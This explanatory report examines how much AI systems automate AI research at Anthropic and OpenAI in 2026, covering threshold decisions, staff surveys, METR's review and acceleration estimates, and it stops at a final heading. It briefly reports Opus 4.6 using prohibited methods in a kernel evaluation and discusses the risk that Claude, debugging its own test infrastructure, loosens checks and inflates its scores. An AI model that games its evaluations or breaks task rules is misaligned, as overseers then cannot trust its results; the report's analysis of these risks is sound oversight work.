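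For now, the best protection comes from checks that don't rely on a model's judgement. Tests pass or fail, the old Messages API provided answers to compare against, and employees who try a feature first will notice if it hangs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes the combination as layers of automated verification, AI review and human approval based on risk. This is a sensible use of people's time when nobody can read 30,000 changes a day. But Claude also writes many of the tests, and a new feature has no old version to compare it with, so somebody still has to check that it does what people wanted.

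That person needs to know the product well. Wang says one of the two purposes of code review is to spread knowledge of the codebase through the team. People learn less about code they don't read. InfoQ reports that nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the codebase. That was surely true of most large codebases before AI, but at least two people used to understand each new part, the writer and the reviewer, and now there may be nobody who does.

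All of this works best for products, where someone tends to notice a bad change and the team can undo it in minutes. Research code often fails silently. If a script accidentally trains a model on some of its test questions, nothing crashes and no customer complains. The model's score goes up, and the researcher may spend the next month building on an invalid result.

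## What the February 2026 model reports said about replacing researchers

Two days after Mike Krieger's talk, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, along with a formal finding that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher. Anthropic's safety rules required it to make this judgment. The company was less sure of its answer than it had been for any earlier model, and it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

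### How the new models helped to build themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both described using AI to develop the models they released on 5 February. Anthropic's announcement said "We build Claude with Claude" and that "every new model first gets tested on our own work". Anthropic staff had therefore almost certainly used some version of Opus 4.6 by the time of Krieger's talk.

The announcement doesn't specify which parts of the work Claude did, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives one example. Staff were short of time and relied heavily on the model to analyse results and "debug its own evaluation infrastructure", the software that gives a model its test tasks and marks the results.

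Anthropic disclosed that using Claude to debug its own tests was a risk. For example, Claude can quickly fix a marking program that rejects correct answers ending with an extra space. But if the fix also lets some wrong answers through, Claude's score goes up, and an engineer in a hurry may not notice. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That argument is slightly circular, since some of the evidence presumably came from tests that Claude had helped to debug. Still, an honest mistake seems more likely than sabotage.

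OpenAI made a bolder claim in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), calling its new coding model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The team had used early versions to "debug its own training, manage its own deployment" and interpret test results.

The examples are more ordinary than "creating itself" suggests. Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor the training run and propose fixes. Engineers used it to find bugs in the software around the model. When one researcher wanted to know how much more the new model got done per turn, Codex wrote simple programs to search the session logs for signs of progress, then reported the results. A data scientist used it to analyse thousands of data points, and it summarised the main findings in under three minutes.

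This is skilled work, and it forms a loop, because staff used early versions of the model to improve later ones. But people seem to have chosen the problems and decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI says that Codex greatly accelerated its teams but doesn't say by how much. Neither company claims that its model decided how to train the next one.

### The junior researcher threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safety measures the company should have in place as its models become more capable. The version in force on 5 February was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A model crossed its "AI R&D-4" threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. (R&D means research and development.)

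The word "fully" makes this a demanding standard. A model that did 90% of a junior researcher's work but needed a person for the rest wouldn't meet it. Anthropic also specifies that the model must keep longer projects on course, not just do most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks.

Anthropic could have released Opus 4.6 even if the model had crossed the threshold. The policy would have required a certain level of security, which the model already had, and a written case explaining how the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had promised to write such reports for its more capable models anyway, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Its own rules therefore gave it little reason to decide that the model fell short. Announcing that Claude could replace junior researchers would still have been a major step for other reasons.

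### Why the automatic tests didn't settle it

Anthropic had built tests that it expected any entry-level researcher to pass. If a model failed them, Anthropic could safely conclude that the model wasn't ready to replace such a researcher, but passing was much weaker evidence that it was ready, because the job includes plenty that the tests leave out. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was passing most of the tests.

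| Test | Opus 4.6's result | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip | 190 times faster; 427 times with an experimental scaffold | 100 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 20.96 and 21.99 in two versions | 12 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | Error of 5.86 | 5.3 |
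| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 65.8% of the complex tests | 90% |
| Small research projects | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Fixing difficult bugs in open-source software | 21.24 of 45 on average | More than 22.5 |

The scores also overstate how well the model would do as a colleague. Anthropic ran each evaluation 30 times and usually reported the best result. This is a sensible way to find out what a model might be capable of, but a manager who gives a junior researcher a task doesn't get to choose from 30 attempts. In two parts of the kernel evaluation, Opus 4.6 also repeatedly used methods that the instructions prohibited.

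For the test in the last row, Anthropic chose bugs that would take a person more than an hour to fix, and Opus 4.6 solved slightly fewer than half of them on an average run. Opus 4.5, which was on sale when Krieger spoke, did about as well. Krieger could still truthfully say that Claude was writing effectively all the code for most products, because when Claude's first attempt fails, an engineer can explain the problem and have Claude write another.

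The kernel result shows why Anthropic found the decision difficult. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 did roughly a day's work with the standard scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, and more than a week's work with an experimental one. Anthropic therefore had to consider how well Opus 4.6 might perform with scaffolds that nobody had built yet, as well as how it performed in February.

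### The survey of 16 employees

After finishing most of the tests, Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff about Opus 4.6. The main question was whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools would make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Eleven said this was unlikely. Three said it was likely, and two thought that Opus 4.6 could already replace such a researcher. Anthropic then contacted those five. Some of their other answers were inconsistent with this view, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them personally. Anthropic reports that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

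The respondents also estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling of productivity. The mean was 152%, but a single answer of 700% could account for much of the gap between the mean and the median. If all 16 gave a figure and only one said 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%.

Their comments show that they thought the model had enough "raw power" for an entry-level researcher's work, and several said it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some help. But it missed consequences of its changes that the tests didn't cover, was slow to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. It also couldn't manage a typically vague week-long task by itself or judge which work mattered most to the company.

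Besides opinions, Anthropic had records of how its staff used Claude Code. These included a "significant number" of real research and development tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is probably the best evidence in the system card that the model fell short, because it comes from actual work, but Anthropic doesn't say how many failures there were or describe the tasks.

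The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and chief executive Dario Amodei made the final decision that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic called the case for this decision "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold.

In his review *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the use of an employee survey with "Yikes." In the second part, he agreed with releasing the model under the existing protections but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and wouldn't reliably get the right answer for a future Opus 5.

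### METR's review of the Risk Report

Later in February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used the same survey to support a broader conclusion, that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development was "very low". It argued that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate all the work needed for progress in AI, and treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It said the model might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers, but only on "well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria".

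METR, the non-profit that ran the 2025 trial of developers' speed, reviewed this argument. It saw material the public did not, including the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress. METR also had its own measurements of the model.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed largely because of its own tests and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

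That second piece of evidence is fairly strong, because someone who had automated a whole field would have had good reason to tell people. But it only became available after the release, so it couldn't have helped Anthropic decide on 5 February.

METR's most important criticism of the survey was that its lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. Someone who thought there was a 45% chance that Claude could replace a junior researcher by May would have chosen the same option as someone who thought it was impossible. All 16 respondents could have considered it a serious possibility, and the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

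The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. The form was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a stricter set of safeguards), and it told staff their answers would help decide whether to rule that level in or out. The main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems and the small sample minor.

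The follow-up is harder to defend because Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied that the model was close to replacing a researcher. This could lower the number who thought replacement was likely but couldn't raise it, even though some of the other eleven might also have misunderstood the threshold, perhaps by imagining a more senior researcher. Asking people to clarify inconsistent answers is reasonable, though, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them.

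One of the five never directly withdrew their answer, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this missing response as a no.

| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but it leaves open what the person would have said about the actual threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report and wrote an updated review on that assumption.

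Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't, and METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions. METR wants future reviews to go ahead without such a veto.

### What 16 insiders can tell us

People who work with junior researchers every day know what the job involves, including parts nobody would think to test. If they keep seeing Claude lose track of a project after two days, that is good evidence it isn't ready to run one. Surveys are also quick, and a company can repeat them with each new model.

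They are much weaker evidence about what a model could do with better tools. To answer Anthropic's main question, staff had to predict the results of three months of engineering around a model that many of them had presumably just started using. METR was especially sceptical of this part, and its 2025 trial had shown that developers can misjudge how much AI helps them even on tasks they have just finished.

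Sixteen people are also too few to show what Anthropic's staff as a whole believed. The sample wasn't random, but even if it had been, five yes answers would be compatible with 11% to 59% of staff agreeing (a 95% confidence range). Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, because heavy users of Claude may have work that is unusually easy to automate. As the company acknowledged, the drawback is that people who use Claude less know less about what it can do.

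A better test than surveying Anthropic's staff would be to give Claude a few dozen assignments that junior researchers had received, to do without help in the same amount of time, and ask supervisors to grade the results without knowing who did the work. This would be slow and expensive, but it would measure the quality of Claude's work directly. A much larger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely, but the staff could still all be wrong in the same way.

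### Writing all the code without doing the whole job

Krieger's claim and Anthropic's finding were about different jobs. Claude needs someone to tell it what the code should do, but a researcher has to work much of that out herself, often from a vague question.

Suppose a junior researcher has a week to find out whether removing near-duplicate documents from training data makes a model better at arithmetic. She has to decide how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates and how large a model to train. On Wednesday the results look excellent, but then she notices that she trained the two models she is comparing for different lengths of time. When she fixes that, the improvement nearly disappears, and she has to decide whether the small remaining difference is worth another week.

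Claude could write all the code for this project and still give the wrong answer if it didn't notice the difference in training time.

Long projects also leave more room for mistakes. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step project without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A person who checks in twice a day can catch most of the mistakes and ask Claude to correct them, so the project can succeed with Claude still writing all the code. The "human handholding" in the survey comments probably included a lot of this checking.

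The finding that Claude couldn't replace a junior researcher also doesn't mean that it had little effect on research. METR pointed out that AI could carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. That wouldn't be full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously. The Risk Report did little to rule this out. Its main evidence on speed was an early-stage estimate that progress had been "relatively steady" over the past year or so, in which Anthropic had low confidence. (Anthropic has since published ratings of how much of its research work Claude carries out.)

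Anthropic dropped the junior researcher threshold on 24 February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the threshold with a test of whether a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The new test closely resembles AI R&D-5, the higher of the old policy's two research thresholds.

The old policy explains how to put a number on that progress. It uses effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. From 2018 to 2024, by Anthropic's rough estimate, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training another 3-fold:

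4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year.

At that rate, effective compute grows in two years by a factor of 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. A model would cross the old AI R&D-5 threshold if progress on that scale happened, or looked likely to happen, within one year.

The median respondent in February said that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this isn't enough to meet the new threshold, which refers to the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling productivity may not produce two years of progress in one, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments.

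## How much of Anthropic's AI research Claude carries out

By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to ratings the company published in September. "Leading" means Claude did most of a task after a person asked for it in general terms. The figure was under 1% in February, when Mike Krieger said Claude was writing effectively all the code for most products.

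Krieger's claim and the February rating can both be accurate. If an engineer corrects Claude's plan and checks every step, Claude can write all of her code without leading the task.

### The six phases of AI research

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves what AI systems can do. It counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. By that definition, a tool that completes a programmer's line of code already automates AI research, so the useful question is how much of the work AI does, and which parts.

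In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to list the tasks that make up AI research. Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks they involve. But the tasks in its closest entry to an AI researcher are very broad. One is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers most of what anyone at Anthropic does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore offers a new list of more than sixty tasks. The researchers split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate the halves at very different times.

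They grouped the tasks into six phases. The junior researcher who wanted to know whether removing near-duplicate documents makes a model better at arithmetic would go through all of them:

- **Decide.** She picks this question over the others she could spend the week on.
- **Design.** She settles how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates, and how large a model to train.
- **Build.** She or Claude writes the code that removes the duplicates and trains the models.
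- **Run.** She starts the training and watches for crashes.
- **Analyse.** She notices that she trained the two models for different lengths of time.
- **Communicate.** She tells her colleagues what she found and how far to trust it.

Most of the code is written in the build phase, though running and analysing an experiment usually take a few short scripts too. The AI-written share of merged code therefore mainly measures work in the build phase. The run phase is bigger than this example suggests, because Epoch AI includes keeping large computer clusters working and finished models available to customers.

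For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Epoch AI asked AI researchers what AI would automate over the next five years. They unanimously expected automation to concentrate on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic rated its own work on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measures that would let the public follow how fast AI is developing. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method.

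Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged how automated each task was.

| Level | What AI does | Share of the work, August 2026 |
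|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Under 10% for AL0, AL1 and AL2 together |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything | |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | At least 64% or so |
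| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| AL5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

(Anthropic gave the share at AL3 or above as over 90%. The 64% comes from subtracting the 26%.)

Claude can "lead" a task (AL4) that a person chose. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow and Claude does nearly everything, Claude has led that task. The headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) is therefore easy to misread as meaning that Claude is in charge of a quarter of the research programme. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains the concern about moving from "collaborates" to "leads" as one of AI making more consequential decisions,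 such as where to take AI research. That could happen, but Claude would be setting the direction of research only if the tasks in the decide phase reached AL4 too, and the overall 26% doesn't show whether any have.

The 26% also depends on how much each category counts. If all 378 detailed categories count equally, Claude leads about 98 of them. But if those 98 had 20 sampled tasks each, and the average across all categories was 40, Claude would lead only 13% of the sampled tasks. Weighting each category by the hours people used to spend on it would give another figure. IT之家 doesn't report which method Anthropic used.

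Rating whole categories may hide some work that Claude does alone, such as the pull requests that Boris Cherny wakes up to. If Claude fixes nine out of ten failing tests with nobody involved but needs a person's help with the tenth, a rater could reasonably put "fixing failing tests" at AL4. The absence of AL5 work therefore doesn't mean that a person took part in every task.

### The February figure and the problem of Claude rating Claude

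The February figure is the less reliable of the two. Anthropic took its task list from July's records, so it couldn't have used that list to rate February's work at the time. Either Claude reviewed old records or Anthropic estimated the earlier levels another way, and IT之家 doesn't report which.

Using a July list to look back at February leaves out anything people did in February but had given up by July, and it includes work that hardly existed in February, such as managing large groups of agents. Old records may also be vague about who did what. Nobody can tell from a February message like "fixed the data loader" whether Claude found the fault or only typed the correction.

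Still, the share very probably rose a lot. Anthropic's staff got much stronger models over those months and ran many more agents. A low figure for February also fits the complaints staff made in that month's survey about vague, week-long tasks.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may nonetheless make the change look more sudden than it was, because the index counts only tasks that reach a threshold. If Claude did slightly less than "most" of each of 100 tasks in February, and by August did just enough of 26 of them to count as "most", the share at AL4 would rise from 0% to 26%. The average level would rise only from 3 to 3.26.

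That line is also hard to draw. One rater might put the PDF example at AL4 because Claude completed most of the task from a general request, while another might choose AL3 because the engineer made the important decisions. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and its researchers had no product of their own at stake when they rated tasks for a public discussion document.

Suppose the true share in August was 20%, all other tasks were at AL3, and the rater put one task in ten on the wrong side of the line between AL3 and AL4. It would have reported 26%, because it would have mistaken more AL3 tasks for AL4 than the reverse. The same error rate would have produced a figure of about 10% for February even if Claude had led nothing, but the published figure was under 1%. Random mistakes are therefore probably rarer than one in ten, unless nearly all of February's tasks were well short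 of AL4.

A consistent bias would be harder to spot. Agents log everything they do, but if a researcher works out the answer on a walk and types one sentence to Claude, that sentence is the only record of her work. A rater working from written records will tend to miss her part. Using a separate Claude for the final rating doesn't help, because it relies on what the first Claude found. The two may also judge which part of a job is important in similar ways.

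Anthropic could check this fairly easily by asking the people who did a few hundred of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data, partly so they can monitor measures like this one. Until someone has checked the 26% figure, it is safer to treat it as rough and put more weight on later changes in it, provided Anthropic keeps the method the same.

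### Making training code faster

Anthropic's June essay describes three experiments on what Claude can do in research. They are narrower than the index but compare Claude with people more directly.

In one test, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up some code as much as possible. The code trains a small AI model, and the new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

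(This is presumably the test on which Claude Opus 4.6 managed 34 times in February, though that may have been its best attempt, while the June figures are averages.)

Speedups multiply, so a person who made the code 4 times faster each day would make it 16 times faster in two days and 64 times faster in three. The second day would surely be harder than the first, because the easy improvements would already have been made. Even so, Claude's 52-fold speedup is equivalent to less than three such successful days of work, and doesn't show that Claude is thirteen times as good as a person.

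Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have spent years tuning the code for the company's largest training runs, so there is much less room to speed it up, and Anthropic does not now train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same code, and it shows a very large improvement in eleven months.

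This test suits Claude because someone else chose the goal, success is measured by time, and little is lost when an attempt fails. In Epoch AI's terms, people had already done the deciding and most of the designing.

### Choosing the next step

Another experiment comes closer to testing judgement. Anthropic looked through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before later correcting it. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

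Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April. The difference is about 17 moments out of 129, which is probably slightly too large to be due to chance.

Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so Claude could win half of them without being as good as a researcher. Anthropic acknowledges this, and it ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions won about 20% of the time in that test.

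We can combine the two results roughly. If one in five of a researcher's decisions is a detour and the rest are strong, Claude would have the better idea in

0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 29%

of cases. For Claude to win half of them, detours would have to make up more than two thirds of all the researcher's decisions. Real sessions contain plenty of moments that are neither, so this is only a sketch, but it does suggest that researchers who always took Claude's advice would have done worse in early 2026.

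The comparison was also unequal, because the judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's step, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion. If the researcher checks the network and finds nothing wrong, that counts against her. Claude's suggestion to check the memory settings might have wasted just as much time, but there is no outcome to show it. This favours Claude at the 129 bad moments and the researcher, whose step succeeded, at the 127 good ones. The 64% is therefore probably too high, and the 20% too low.

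Claude could still be very useful as a second opinion. It does best when a researcher already feels stuck, but people on a detour often don't feel stuck, so they may not ask for one.

### The project that agents ran themselves

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of a research project in which Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and a weak model can stand in for the people.

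The score has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Researchers measure how much of the gap a method recovers:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, recovering 23% of the gap means getting 64.6% right, and recovering 97% means getting 79.4%.

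Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. The Next Web reports that nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a common forum. They proposed and tested hypotheses and built on one another's results for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

The agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working an ordinary week put in about 80. That makes the comparison less fair as a measure of skill, but it is still a fair measure of what a company can get done in a week, since nine agents can work 800 hours in under four days and $18,000 is not much for a research result.

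Anthropic also cautions that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. A possible reason is that when nine agents can check every idea against a score, some of what they find will work only for the models and questions they are working with. Human researchers also find such results, but they usually can't try as many ideas.

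Even with those limits, this goes beyond what the researchers interviewed in 2024 expected over the following five years. They expected people to keep forming the hypotheses and analysing the results. In this case agents did both within two years, though on a problem that came with a way to score results.

### OpenAI's research intern

Eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

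OpenAI's "intern" standard is much easier to meet than the one Anthropic dropped in February, which required a model to fully replace a junior researcher. An intern can rely on someone else to define the task and supervise the work. That would be around AL3 or AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, so the two companies seem to be describing a similar situation.

OpenAI's figures show that the intern still needs direction, since people stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November update reporting that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help. Agents can therefore contribute to tasks lasting several days well before people can leave them to work alone on tasks of a few hours.

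The November results also suggest that AI still struggles with some kinds of code, as well as judgement. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which belong to the run phase. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model to answer users' requests. Inference code has to make the most of specific hardware, and mistakes in it can slow down every answer a company's model gives. A model can fail at most of the hardest code and still write 90% of a company's lines, if there is little of that code or a person helps.

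OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday among its researchers. The nearest figure for Anthropic is the six agent hours per employee hour that Wilmers and colleagues report for August, but that covers the whole company. Neither figure measures output, because an agent may spend an hour on a hopeless approach or take ten minutes to finish a task that would take a person all day.

OpenAI also found that planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because plans are short. If an agent writes a one-page plan and then 3,000 lines of code, planning is a tiny share of its output even though it did all of the planning. People probably do most of the planning at OpenAI, since the company says that they still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions is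 a better guide to who does the planning because it counted planning decisions rather than text.

### Whether choosing the problem matters most

People still choose the problems in all of this work, and many researchers would argue that this choice matters most. On that view, AI progress would still depend on the few people who know what is worth trying, even if Claude did 90% of the tasks on Epoch AI's list.

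Anthropic takes this objection seriously and gives three replies. The main one is that big ideas play a small part in AI progress. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well.

That seems right about the history, but incremental work takes judgement too. The junior researcher's project was very incremental, and it depended on her catching the mistake in the training times. Anthropic says research taste includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Researchers make those decisions every day, and Claude's results at the 127 strong moments suggest that they were still better at them than Claude in early 2026.

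The value of judgement in choosing experiments depends largely on how much computing power each one takes. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which five would work, and enough computing power to test ten a month. If it picks at random, it finds one good idea every two months on average. If its picks are three times as likely to work, it finds three in that time. Even if Claude wrote the code instantly, neither rate would change, because computing power limits how many ideas the team can test.

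With small experiments, the team could test all 100 ideas and choose by score. The nine agents did roughly this, so their success is weak evidence on whether Claude should choose what goes into a training run that costs many millions of dollars. Epoch AI listed some decisions of this kind separately, such as whether to scale up a particular training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to make them.

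Claude can relieve the shortage of computing power to some extent. If it makes the team's code run twice as fast, the team can test 20 ideas a month and find twice as many good ones. But coding agents use computing power too. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of it a day, more than the whole nine-agent project cost.

Anthropic's second reply is that Claude doesn't need good taste to speed up research a great deal, because people who hand over the rest of the work can spend nearly all their time on choosing. This is the most convincing of the three. A researcher who used to test one idea a week and can now direct five projects gets more out of whatever judgement she has. Her attention eventually runs out, and Anthropic admits that its staff already have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. But that is a limit on how much faster the work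 can go, and it doesn't make the gain any less real. (How much faster it has gone at Anthropic is the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

The third reply is that AI may develop taste in choosing experiments, just as it learned to explain jokes after being bad at it. Anthropic's evidence for this, the rise from 51% to 64%, is thin. But people who predicted that AI would stay bad at something have often been wrong lately, and nobody has given a good reason why choosing experiments should be fundamentally different from the other things Claude has learned.

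Forecasts of full automation depend heavily on this last point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's ratings and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The first date is reasonable as an extrapolation. A straight line through the February and August figures has Claude leading half the work by February 2027, and an S-shaped curve, which is more usual when a technology spreads, has it doing so by October 2026. The second date has much less support, because no category of work had reached AL5 by August, so there is no trend to extend. The tasks in the decide phase may well be the last to reach that level.

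Anthropic could test Claude's research taste more directly than it has. It must have records of hundreds of experiments that its researchers proposed and then ran. It could show the proposals to Claude and researchers who don't know the results, ask both which would work, and compare their answers with what happened. Unlike the test with the 129 moments, this would score everyone on ideas that somebody had tried.

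## Whether AI has sped up Anthropic's progress: outside assessments

After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had been before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. But METR couldn't publish most of the evidence that convinced it, and it wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Five days after METR published its conclusion, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. How fast models improve matters more for safety than the share of code Claude writes, because it determines how much time people have to prepare for each new model.

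### From faster researchers to faster progress

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Faster researchers help only with the methods, and they still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, appeared in April 2026, just after Anthropic reported the March poll in which the median answer was a fourfold productivity gain. Greenblatt thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely. He wrote that if he came to believe in one, he would shorten his median forecast for an AI that fully automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

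By a true gain he meant that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who did everything four times faster without it, including meetings and thinking. People can easily report a fourfold gain that falls well short of this. Suppose an engineer, with AI, finishes important work that would have taken her 60 hours by hand, plus charts that would have taken another 100, all in a 40-hour week. Doing the same work without AI would take four times as long. But if the charts are worth very little, AI has made her only about 1.5 times as productive. (The March poll did ask staff to leave such extras out.)

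Greenblatt then estimated how much a true gain would speed up AI progress. In his formula, research depends on both labour and computing power for experiments:

research speed = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment computing power)^0.45.

If labour becomes four times faster and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes

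2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast.

Doubling progress would require labour to be about 5.3 times faster. The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour, and he also considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent for labour | Overall progress if labour is 4 times faster | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 21 times |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's best guess) | 1.75 times as fast | 5.3 times |
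| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7 times |

Anthropic's own estimate of the uplift needed for a doubling was far higher. The system card for Mythos Preview put it at "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40 times. That implies an exponent for labour of about 0.25, below Greenblatt's whole range. He allowed that Anthropic might have meant a survey answer of 40 rather than a true gain of 40, but he wanted it to publish its reasoning. A company will worry about acceleration much later if it believes a doubling takes a fortyfold gain rather than a fivefold one.

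Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's true gain in April was a factor of about 1.55. By his formula, that would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

### What METR measured

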